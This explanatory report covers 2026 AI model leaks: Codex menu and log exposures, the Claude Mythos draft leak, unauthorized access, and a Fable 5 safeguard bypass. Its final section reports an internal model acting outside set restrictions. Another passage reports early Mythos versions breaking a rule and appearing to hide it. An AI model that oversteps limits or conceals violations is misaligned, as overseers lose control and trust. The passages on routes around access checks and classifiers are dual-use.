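A model missing from the menu may still be available to anyone who knows its name. In its Codex manual, OpenAI defines the `hidden` setting only as keeping a model out of the default menu. Developers who build apps on Codex can also request the hidden entries, and are then responsible for filtering them.

The setting doesn't keep the name secret either. In the January code, the app saves the catalogue to disk before it removes the hidden entries, so a user could open the file and read every name the server had sent. To keep a name secret, OpenAI has to leave the entry out of the customer's catalogue.

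Users can also bypass the menu. OpenAI's *Codex Models* explains that they can set a default model by writing its identifier in a settings file. In the January code, the app passes on this identifier without checking that it is in the catalogue, and uses general settings if it has no information about the model. A sample settings file from OpenAI also has a line for replacing the whole catalogue with the user's own. These options are useful to developers, and they are safe as long as the servers independently check whether each request is allowed.

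To make that decision, a server must identify the user, the requested model and the product that sent the request. When GPT-5.5 launched, for instance, paying customers could use it in Codex but not yet through the API. Willison (2026), in *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API*, got around this by using the Codex connection to run his usual test, asking a model to draw a pelican. The title calls the route "semi-official", and he had also had preview access to the model. If the safeguards that held back the API release were meant to prevent certain uses, they could not do so when people sent the same requests through Codex.

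The menu and the servers can disagree in either direction.

| | Servers accept the request | Servers refuse the request |
|---|---|---|
| Menu shows the model | GPT-5.5 for some Codex users, 22 April 2026 | GPT-5.6 in Codex, early July 2026 |
| Menu omits the model | The full o1, November 2024 | A model that OpenAI has successfully held back |

新智元's *趁火打劫！GPT-5.6三大模型全曝，或定档7月7日* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a video in which the Codex app displayed three versions of GPT-5.6. The app's menu exposed the models' names, but restrictions on OpenAI's servers prevented the user from running them.

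For people to run GPT-5.5 on 22 April, something must have gone wrong with the access check as well as the menu. One list of staff accounts may have controlled both, so that adding the wrong customers to it gave them both the model names and permission to run the models. Or the servers may have had no separate check for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI was relying on customers not knowing the identifier. That would be worse, because customers could easily have guessed "gpt-5.5" after GPT-5.4 and typed it into the settings file before the menu showed it.

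It is also unclear whether users reached an unreleased model in an earlier ChatGPT leak. When the "alpha models" appeared in the menu in September 2025, TestingCatalog reported that two of them, "Agent with truncation" and "Agent with prompt expansion", switched on agent mode, in which ChatGPT uses a browser and other tools. But the names could have referred to new models or to an existing model with different instructions.

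Even after an official launch, the models listed in a user's menu can differ from those the servers will run. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, some people who used it in Codex received intermittent "not found" errors over about two hours, according to a copy of OpenAI's status notice in IsDown's *Elevated errors in Codex* (2026). Other customers couldn't find the model in their menus. In *GPT-5.5 Not Showing in Codex (Windsurf Extension) with ChatGPT Pro*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Pro subscriber asked whether this was normal, and a reply pointed to similar reports from several operating systems and code editors. For each launch, OpenAI has to update many servers and a very large number of installed apps, and they don't all change at the same moment.

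### What a rollback has to change

To end an access leak, the developer first has to block outsiders' requests for the model on its servers. In the o1 case this was probably the only fix that could work, because the model had never been listed in the menu, so OpenAI had no entry to remove. The links that users had posted on X stayed up but stopped working once the servers rejected the model's identifier.

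If OpenAI closes access suddenly, a Codex task that started with GPT-5.5 could fail between two tool calls, after the model has edited some files but not others. OpenAI could let tasks already under way finish, which would prolong the leak. It could also have the router send the remaining requests to GPT-5.4, but the user would then believe GPT-5.5 had written all of the code.

Removing the model names from users' apps takes longer than removing access to the models. If an app saved the faulty catalogue before OpenAI corrected it, the app may load that copy when it restarts and display the names again. To limit this, the server gives each version of the catalogue a tag and includes the current tag in its reply to each user message. In the January code, the app fetches a new catalogue if that tag differs from its own. With a change described in OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026), the app also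 sends its tag to the server, which can reject an outdated tag and make the app refresh its catalogue.

These checks depend on the app contacting the server. An app left open and idle can keep its old menu, because in the January code the command-line version can draw the menu from the list already in memory. A user could therefore have taken a screenshot of GPT-5.5 in the menu after OpenAI had fixed the mistake. This may partly explain why PiunikaWeb wrote that access disappeared "quickly" while King of Computer Media wrote that OpenAI had removed the models "within hours", since they could both be right about different users.

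The model's name can also remain in two other places on the user's machine. Each saved Codex conversation records which model it used, so reopening one from 22 April would bring up the name again. If the user continues with another model, the app gives a warning and adds a one-time instruction about the switch. The user may also have written the name in the settings file, which a new catalogue doesn't change. In both cases, the servers have to keep rejecting the old identifier long after the menus are back to normal.

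A name built into the app itself is the slowest to correct, because users have to install an update. OpenAI had a harmless version of this problem in July 2026, when it revised the instructions and context-window information for GPT-5.6. As sayan-oai explained in *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, the public source code had the new information but the stable version of the app still had the old, so the engineer prepared a hotfix. If the built-in catalogue had contained a secret name, the same fix would have removed it only for people who updated, and anyone could still have read it in an older copy of the app.

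### Mistake or advertisement

Many people doubted that the April leak was an accident. Sam Altman had spent that day trying to win over programmers who were angry with Anthropic for removing Claude Code from its Pro plan for some users. He invited them to "Come to the light side". When one replied that he would subscribe immediately if OpenAI released GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 on Thursday, Altman answered with a saluting emoji, and GPT-5.5 came out that Thursday.

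OpenAI was advertising the launch. According to Excélsior, it posted the four characters "NS41" on X the day before the release, without explanation. Users soon worked out that this was "5.5" in Base64, a common way of writing computer data in letters and digits. King of Computer Media wrote that industry insiders widely saw the Codex leak as part of the same campaign, but it named none of them. It also reported that OpenAI reset users' Codex allowances after the leak and never issued a formal explanation.

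The leak came the day before the release, which is consistent with either a deliberate teaser or an accident. This timing is the main argument for a teaser, but accidental leaks are also most likely in the last days before a launch, when engineers add the new model to catalogues, set permissions and move it onto live servers. OpenAI was preparing outside access to o1 when that model leaked, and the company admitted that leak was a mistake. Altman's hints don't help much either, since he could have been promoting a Thursday launch without knowing about the menu.

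The contents of the menu are more informative, and they suggest that the exposure wasn't meant to promote GPT-5.5. OpenAI only needed to show GPT-5.5 for that, but users saw a list of internal models, including several versions of glacier-alpha. Names such as glacier-alpha-block-cy3 meant nothing to customers, and competitors could have learned something about OpenAI's plans from them. About a month later, Dora, in *What Is OpenAI Glacier-Alpha?*, a post on a software company's blog, found no product page or documentation for glacier-alpha, although GPT-5.5 had both. It would be odd to build excitement for a product with no expected launch just before launching a different one.

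A deliberate leak would also have been a clumsy way to get publicity. It would have given an unpredictable number of people a working model, with no announcement to explain its limits and no way for OpenAI to control their first impressions. The "NS41" post attracted attention without those risks. Somebody at OpenAI may have planned the leak and added the other names to make it look real, but nothing published so far supports that. An accident is the better explanation. It happened to suit OpenAI, which may be why the company didn't hurry to explain it.

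## Unreleased model names in Codex messages and code, 2026

Two months before GPT-5.5 appeared in the Codex menu, outsiders learned the name of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, from a screenshot, two drafts of public code and an error message. Nobody reported being able to choose the model, so the leak was mainly of the name. People then tried to work out from the name what OpenAI was testing, and did so again that spring when the name GPT-5.6 appeared in a line of a Codex log.

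### How GPT-5.4 became known

The first exposure was a screenshot posted on X by Tibo, an OpenAI employee who works on Codex. It showed GPT-5.4 in the app's model menu. Tibo deleted the post, but by then other users were sharing screenshots of the menu, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 28 February. Noles (2026), in *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)*, wrote that Tibo had jokingly told him "You saw nothing".

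On 27 February, OpenAI engineer Curtis Hawthorne opened a pull request in the public Codex repository, proposing a code change that anyone could read while other engineers reviewed it. The change would stop Codex from shrinking images before sending them to the model, but only if a feature flag was on and the model was new enough. Codex judges a model's age by the version number in its identifier, so the change had to specify a minimum version. Hawthorne's draft specified "GPT-5.4 or newer".

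People posted the line on X immediately. Within hours the draft had changed to "gpt-5.3-codex or newer", and the final description, *Add under-development original-resolution view_image support* (Hawthorne, 2026), has the same wording. The edit hid the name but also changed the program, since GPT-5.3-Codex would now receive full-size images too. This had little effect because the function was unfinished and its flag was off for ordinary users.

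OpenAI removed the old wording with force pushes, which replace a draft's earlier history with a new one. AI Scroll's *OpenAI's Next Model GPT-5.4 Launch Imminent* and the newsletter Natural 20 both counted seven of them over five hours, and Natural 20 called it "a fire drill", which may be an exaggeration. Hawthorne's description lists three linked pull requests that he managed with a special tool. Engineers who work this way force-push routinely, because correcting one change often means rewriting the others. Some of the seven may therefore have been ordinary revisions, though the removal of the name itself looks deliberate.

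By 2 March a second engineer had made the same mistake. A draft for a new Codex command described it as a way to "toggle Fast mode for GPT-5.4", and the code also used gpt-5.4 as a value. OpenAI removed these references within hours as well. The final description in *add fast mode toggle* (pash-openai, 2026) doesn't name any model, but it explains that the command only makes the app request priority service from the servers. This settled a question the leak had raised for Noles, who had wondered whether OpenAI was building a speed-optimised version of GPT-5.4.

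On the evening of Monday 2 March, Noles was using Codex when OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards blocked him. The error message referred to a model called gpt-5.4-ab-arm1-1020-1p-codexswic-ev3. According to Noles, several other users had received errors with nearly identical model names.

PiunikaWeb had said that the first mention in the code might be a copying mistake or a placeholder. This became harder to believe once the name had also come from two engineers and an error message. OpenAI ended the doubt on 3 March by posting "5.4 sooner than you Think" on X (Gülen, 2026, *New GPT-5.4 model to feature “extreme” reasoning*). It released the model two days later.

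### Reading the label in the error message

OpenAI has not published a key to its internal model names. Noles offered a reading of each part, but most of it is guesswork.

| Part | Noles's reading | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | The model and its version | Confirmed by the release on 5 March |
| ab | An A/B test | Likely |
| arm1 | Servers with ARM chips | Unlikely; more naturally, a group in the test |
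| 1020 | A build or configuration number | Unknown; it could also be a date |
| 1p | "One-pass" generation | Unknown; "first-party", meaning OpenAI's own products, fits at least as well |
| codexswic | A configuration for Codex | "codex" is clear, "swic" is not |
| ev3 | Experiment variant 3 | Unknown; "ev" could also stand for "evaluation" |

The most informative part is probably "arm1". In an experiment, an arm is a group of participants who all receive the same treatment, such as the patients in a drug trial who take a placebo. Directly after "ab", that meaning is much more natural than ARM, the family of computer chips. Noles mentioned that Codex users with ARM-based Macs had seen similar flags, but those flags would describe the user's computer, while this label was for a model on OpenAI's servers.

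"First arm" doesn't show what the test compared. If OpenAI was comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.3-Codex, arm1 was the group with the new model, because a label for the old model would be unlikely to begin with gpt-5.4. But OpenAI may instead have been comparing two versions of GPT-5.4, perhaps with different instructions or amounts of reasoning. The label also doesn't show how many people were in the test or whether they were customers chosen at random.

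Users could have tested which reading of "arm1" was right by collecting more error messages. In an A/B test that assigns people to groups, the same person should see the same arm every time. If the label instead described one of two equally busy sets of machines, and the router chose between them at random for each request, the chance of ten messages in a row all containing "arm1" would be about 1 in 1,000. Sticky routing, which keeps a person on the same machines, would weaken this check, so users would have needed to collect the messages over several days.

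OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes safeguards against misuse of the model for cyberattacks, based on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. If Noles's request was bound for GPT-5.4, the block is some evidence that at least some of those safeguards were already working three days before the launch.

### Which model gave the answer

A blocked request doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 had answered Noles's earlier ones. He thought Codex had become much faster and more thorough, but admitted he could be imagining the improvement because he was excited. He could have looked for better evidence in the data that came with each answer, as another Codex user had done three weeks earlier.

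In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, a Pro subscriber described using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning and finding that it suddenly became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The user turned on detailed logging, and the log entry for a completed response on 12 February showed an older model, gpt-5.2-2025-12-11.

An OpenAI policy explains this. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as having high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable of cyberattacks. The monitors sometimes flag innocent work. At first, the checks also applied to whole accounts, so a programmer could lose the newer model for more than one request. Customers could regain access by verifying their identity, though the Hacker News user complained that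 the problem returned even after verification.

The Hacker News user had to search a log to find this out because Codex did not yet warn everyone about a switch. OpenAI added a warning to the app's code on 16 February. In *add(core): safety check downgrade warning*, Matin (2026) described how the app compared the model it had requested with the one the server reported. It could read the reported model from the response header, which is a set of labels sent with a reply, or from the body, which contains the reply itself.

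The next day OpenAI stopped using the name in the body. Rao (2026), in *Chore*, explained that only the header was guaranteed to contain the correct identifier and that ignoring the body would reduce false alarms. Some false alarms probably occurred because the body can contain a model's name with a date added at the end, which a simple comparison would treat as a different model.

The model name in the Hacker News user's log came from the body, which is the less reliable kind of evidence, but it was probably correct. A date added to the end of a name would not explain the difference between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was also the fallback in OpenAI's policy, and the user had noticed a change before looking at the log.

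Finding GPT-5.4 in his response data would have given Noles much better evidence than his impression of speed. Finding the expected name, gpt-5.3-codex, would have been less informative. A company running an A/B test has a reason to show both groups the same name, since people who know they have the new model may rate it differently.

### One log entry and GPT-5.6

In May 2026 several websites reported that GPT-5.6 had appeared in OpenAI's "Codex backend logs". The reports go back to one researcher, Haider, who posts about AI. According to WaveSpeed's *GPT-5.6 Just Showed Up in OpenAI's Codex Logs* (2026), a software company's blog post, he saw a single entry that pointed to gpt-5.6 while the others pointed to gpt-5.5. The entry was reproducible for a short time, and later session files mentioned only gpt-5.5. Haider called the entry "more like a bug" than a deliberate disclosure.

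The date of the sighting is uncertain. *GPT-5.6 'Iris' Leak* (Editor J) puts it on 28 April, five days after the release of GPT-5.5, while *GPT-5.6 Canary Signals and Codex CLI Readiness* (Vaughan, 2026) puts it in mid-May. Vaughan cited the WaveSpeed article, which was written in mid-May, and may have mistaken its date for the date of the sighting.

The idea that OpenAI was running a canary deployment came mainly from commentators. WaveSpeed credited it to another site, BigGo. Either a canary or a wrong setting could explain a stray entry. If OpenAI had sent 1% of requests to GPT-5.6 at random, someone who made 100 requests would have had a 63% chance of getting at least one answer from it.

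The few known details don't fit a canary especially well. If the router had picked individual requests at random, Haider would have had trouble reproducing the result, because nearly all his later requests would have gone to GPT-5.5. If it had picked users, he should have seen several entries, not just one. "Reproducible" may only mean that the entry was still there when he looked again, which wouldn't be evidence of a canary.

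The word "rollout" is also misleading. WaveSpeed wrote of "rollout logs" and concluded that GPT-5.6 was part of the system OpenAI uses to introduce models. Vaughan drew the same conclusion on 3 June. But five days later, in *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle*, Vaughan (2026) explained that Codex saves every conversation on the user's own computer in a file whose name begins with "rollout". These files have nothing to do with a staged rollout. Haider was probably looking at one of them, since outsiders can easily read their own session files but can't normally read OpenAI's server logs.

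This makes the entry weaker evidence. For each turn, the session file records the model along with settings such as which actions need the user's approval. If the gpt-5.6 entry was in that part of the file, it shows only which model the app was set to use. The servers might have rejected the request or sent it to GPT-5.5. WaveSpeed and Vaughan both took the entry as proof that GPT-5.6 was a working model that could handle Codex tasks. OpenAI did turn out to have such a model, but the entry alone didn't prove it.

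WaveSpeed went further and suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 with a redesigned reward system to get rid of the goblins. The log entry did not support this. It contained a name but no configuration, as the same article pointed out.

Developers who tried to use the model provided better evidence, if the reports are accurate. Editor J reported that requests for gpt-5.6 at first returned a "model not supported" error, but that developers with Pro accounts received answers in early May, which would make this an access leak. The model's answers gave its name as openai/gpt-5.6, but this is weak evidence because a model can be wrong about its own name. According to the same article, TestingCatalog sent the model more than 1.05 million tokens at once, above the limit for GPT-5.5, and the servers accepted them. This is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a label, although OpenAI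 could have raised the limit on an existing model.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have commented on the log entry. It first announced GPT‑5.6 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which opened a limited preview of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June. General release followed on 9 July, after the US administration had asked for a delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). In mid-May, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket, who couldn't have learned of a government request from the leaked entry, had put the chance of a public release by 30 June at 89%.

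Editor J also listed three codenames from the logs: iris-alpha, ember-alpha and beacon-alpha. So far, the only link between these and Sol, Terra and Luna is that each set has three names.

### GPT-6 Astra in a feature flag

A screenshot from 3 September 2026 showed strings containing gpt-6-astra in a feature flag. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra the same day, so this exposure revealed much less than the earlier ones, and the strings could have been part of the launch. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quoted OpenAI's plan to start with "a limited set of organizations" and add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A flag would be a convenient way to do that. The flag doesn't prove that the person who took the screenshot could use Astra.

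According to AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post also appeared and then disappeared for a while. News organisations briefed in advance were already publishing. Reuters ran its story at 2:03 pm Eastern time, and OpenAI's post was still missing nearly 40 minutes later.

### Why names escape and deletion seldom helps

Apps often need changes to work with a new model, so engineers write the code before the model launches. Because OpenAI develops much of Codex in public, a version number in that code can reveal an unreleased model's name. OpenAI could avoid this by moving such details to the model catalogue on its servers or by using a neutral placeholder until launch.

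A detailed label in an error message helps engineers because a user's screenshot shows them which version and test group to investigate. The message could instead contain a random reference number, which OpenAI's staff could look up in their own records. The response in the Hacker News user's log already had one. Model names are harder to remove from response data because customers have good reasons to want them there, such as detecting an unannounced switch. Users can inspect any flag a company sends to an app, even if the app never displays it.

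Deleting a leaked name mostly limits how many more people see it at the source. OpenAI removed the name from both code drafts within hours, but people had already taken screenshots. GitHub, the site that hosts the Codex repository, normally shows each force push on the pull request's page, so the clean-up was visible too, and people treated it as confirmation. OpenAI also can't delete session files from users' computers.

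Removing the names quickly still limited their spread. Other people keep complete copies of the Codex repository on their own servers, and the descriptions of both changes in those copies don't mention GPT-5.4. If OpenAI had merged the original drafts, the name would have become part of the repository's permanent history and spread to every copy.

### What a leaked name proves

A model name in public code shows that an engineer expected to need it. A name in an error message from the company's servers is stronger evidence, because somebody must have entered it in a live system. Neither proves that the model answered a particular request. The name in a response header is better evidence of that, because OpenAI uses it for its own warnings. An ability that the known model lacks, such as the leaked o1's ability to read images, is even better evidence.

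A model's name is very weak evidence of what it can do. Gülen reported that leaked code suggested a context window of 2 million tokens for GPT-5.4. The released model had 1 million, as Willison noted in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (2026). In May, websites reported a window of 1.5 million tokens for GPT-5.6. In September, leak accounts on X gave the same figure for GPT-6 Astra, whose documented limit is about 1.05 million.

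Such sightings are also a poor guide to timing. GPT-5.4 came out six days after its name appeared in the first code draft, while GPT-5.6 took about ten weeks from the earliest reported sighting to general release. In February, PiunikaWeb spotted signs of an A/B test that seemed to point to a ChatGPT 5.3 launch on a Thursday, but the model did not launch that day.

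## Claude Mythos: leaked drafts and access by invitation, 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. The draft described what the model could do and how the company planned to release it, whereas the code and logs that mentioned GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 revealed little more than the models' names.

The draft was in the file store behind Anthropic's website. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explained that Anthropic ran the site with an outside company's software, which made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Outsiders with some technical knowledge could therefore request close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published, many of them unused images and logos. The business magazine Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on 26 March, and the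 company closed public access the same day. It blamed "human error" and said the files had not involved customer data or its AI systems.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic's draft described Mythos as its most powerful model and far ahead of any other in cybersecurity. Anthropic planned to give a small group of organisations access first, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The draft also introduced "Capybara" as the name of a new tier above Opus, apparently for the same model. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a new model with "early access customers".

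The draft was accurate about the release plan, but Anthropic later dropped the name Capybara and now calls the tier "Mythos-class".

### Capybara in the Claude Code files

On 31 March Anthropic made a second mistake by uploading the source code of Claude Code, not just the finished program, to NPM, a site where developers share software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that about 1,900 files were exposed. Miller (2026), in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, wrote that they were public for about three hours, but gave no source for that figure.

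Roy Paz, a security researcher who had also found the draft announcement, said the code contained further evidence of a model called Capybara. It revealed little new except that engineers, as well as whoever wrote the announcement, were using the name. Paz also expected Anthropic to release a fast and a slow version of the model. The two versions Anthropic released in June differed in their safeguards rather than their speed.

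### Staff first, then about 50 organisations

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since 24 February. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage its internal systems, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. It had never held such a review before an internal deployment.

During internal testing, early versions of the model broke a rule and then appeared to hide it in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. A one-day review could easily miss behaviour that rare. Anthropic had also shared early versions with some outside pilot users. It found no clear cases of such concealment in the final version.

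On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. The model needed little human help to find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and to write programs to exploit them. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back, but the company decided defenders should have it first.

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. News reports often gave the total as 40, which seems to leave out the launch partners. Anthropic later put the total at about 50.

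### Why an invited group is not a canary

Results from a canary deployment apply to other users only if the canary group does similar work. Anthropic chose its Mythos partners because they were unusual, and its terms restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity. Anthropic could learn from them whether the model found real flaws in a browser, but not how well it would help a student with an essay.

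Anthropic could not use its partners' traffic to learn how often a safeguard filter would annoy ordinary users, because the two groups make different requests. As an invented example, a filter might flag 60% of security requests and 2% of all others. It would then flag 60% of requests from partners who do only security work, but about 3.7% of the public's requests if 3% of those concerned security.

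Anthropic monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse, such as attempts to create a computer worm, but didn't block any requests, because legitimate defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. It therefore couldn't use the limited stage to test how well customers would tolerate blocking, or how attackers would try to get round it.

Invited partners can often check the model's answers, which is a great advantage over a random sample of users. A company can find out whether a reported flaw in its own code is real. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, judged that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

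Access by invitation also makes other organisations responsible for keeping the model secure. Partners could reach Mythos through Anthropic's API or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud admitted only organisations on an allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Each organisation then has to control who uses its accounts. Such control hardly matters in an ordinary canary release, because anyone who borrows an account gets a model that will soon be public anyway.

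### The people who got in

On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. This evidence is stronger than what outsiders had for most of the models in the Codex menu, which leaked the next day.

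One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined this person's access with a guess about where the model was running, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). Its members shared information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web, so they may simply have been curious. Bloomberg's source said they had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

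The access lasted at least two weeks, and the group reportedly still had it when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence so far of any effect on its own systems. It doesn't appear to have published its findings, so outsiders don't know when the access ended or whether anyone else had gained access the same way.

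David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports him. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting in an outsider, the chance that at least one does so is 86%. With 8,000 people it is over 99.9%. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently.)

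But the group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, not one of the partners it had chosen for the programme, so a shorter list of partners might not have kept them out. Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily this group got in.

Anthropic's misuse monitoring may not have helped much either, because it looked for dangerous cybersecurity work, which the group reportedly avoided. Ordinary requests could have been a warning sign in a programme restricted to cybersecurity, but that depends on what the contractor's staff were supposed to use the model for, which Anthropic has not explained.

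On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. It doesn't mention the intruders or say whether the company had changed its requirements because of them.

### What the partners found

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The main lesson was that people could no longer check and fix flaws as quickly as the model found them.

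Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos classified 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. More than a third of those checked were therefore false alarms or less serious than Mythos had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

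In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that so few flaws had been fixed and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing the details. The small number of fixes is not very surprising, since many reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Anthropic also has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, because attackers could use them. Still, Schneier is right that outsiders can't check the total of 10,000.

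He also claimed that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, which is harder to defend. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions contained different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so this was not a controlled comparison. But the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on the same tasks and reported that Mythos was the first to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks.

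### The public version

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to invited partners.

The change was less sudden than it looked. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards during the month before the launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 2 June it was looking for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it settled for ones that deliberately blocked many harmless requests, as Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company may also have had a commercial reason to hurry, since it had confidentially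 filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests to Fable 5. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead and the user sees a notice. As a result, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's tests. Mythos 5 did far better.

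Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that would make it give many kinds of harmful help. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services, so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

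At launch, Anthropic said more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to Opus 4.8. That figure must have come from testing before the public release. A security engineer or biologist would see far more switches than the average user.

Anthropic had to withdraw both models three days after the launch. Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. After learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

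Anthropic argued that the order was an overreaction because older and weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in everyday programming. After government approval on 26 June, some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic has kept the two versions separate since then. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model still available only to vetted organisations, though security teams and life scientists can now apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation.

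### What Anthropic could take back

| Exposure | What Anthropic could withdraw | What it could not withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Draft announcement | Public access to the files | Copies, and knowledge of the model and release plan |
| Claude Code source | The faulty upload | Copies of the code, including the name Capybara |
| Use of Mythos Preview | Permission to run the model | Answers the group had already received |

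Journalists and researchers had already read the draft by the time Anthropic closed the file store. Likewise, removing the source code could not stop anyone who had already downloaded it from keeping and sharing it.

An access leak is easier to stop because Anthropic can block an account on its servers. The June suspension showed that the company could even shut off a model for all customers at short notice. Doing that in April would also have cut off the defenders Mythos was meant to help, so Anthropic had reason to find and block only the intruders, which takes longer.

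The answers can still cause harm after access ends. If the group had asked Mythos to write a program that exploited an unknown flaw, the program would have kept working until somebody discovered the flaw and users installed a fix.

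## Models stopped before public release, July and September 2026

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, customers who were already using it lost access. Stopping a model is much less disruptive while only the company's own staff have it. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had done this with a model for very long tasks. In September, it cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what it found in internal tests.

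### The long-running model

The first was an internal OpenAI model. In May, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, explains that the company designed the model to work on its own for very long periods and let staff use it on a limited scale, under monitoring. During this internal deployment, the model sometimes acted outside the restrictions OpenAI had set. The company's tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour, so OpenAI paused access.

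Engineers then turned the incidents into new evaluations, because a test is most useful when its tasks are similar in type and length to real ones. OpenAI found that when the model improved on these evaluations, it also behaved more safely in real use.

The company also retrained the model to remember instructions for longer, because its models had become worse at remembering them as a task went on. For example, a programmer might tell an agent on Monday to leave a certain folder alone, and by Wednesday the agent would have read thousands of pages of other text.

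OpenAI next began monitoring whole sessions. Many safety controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time and either block it or ask the user for approval, so they can miss a problem that only shows across several actions. OpenAI's new monitor follows everything the model has done in a session and can pause it and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for staff to inspect long sessions.

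Before restoring limited access, OpenAI re-ran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, staff had been using the model again for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

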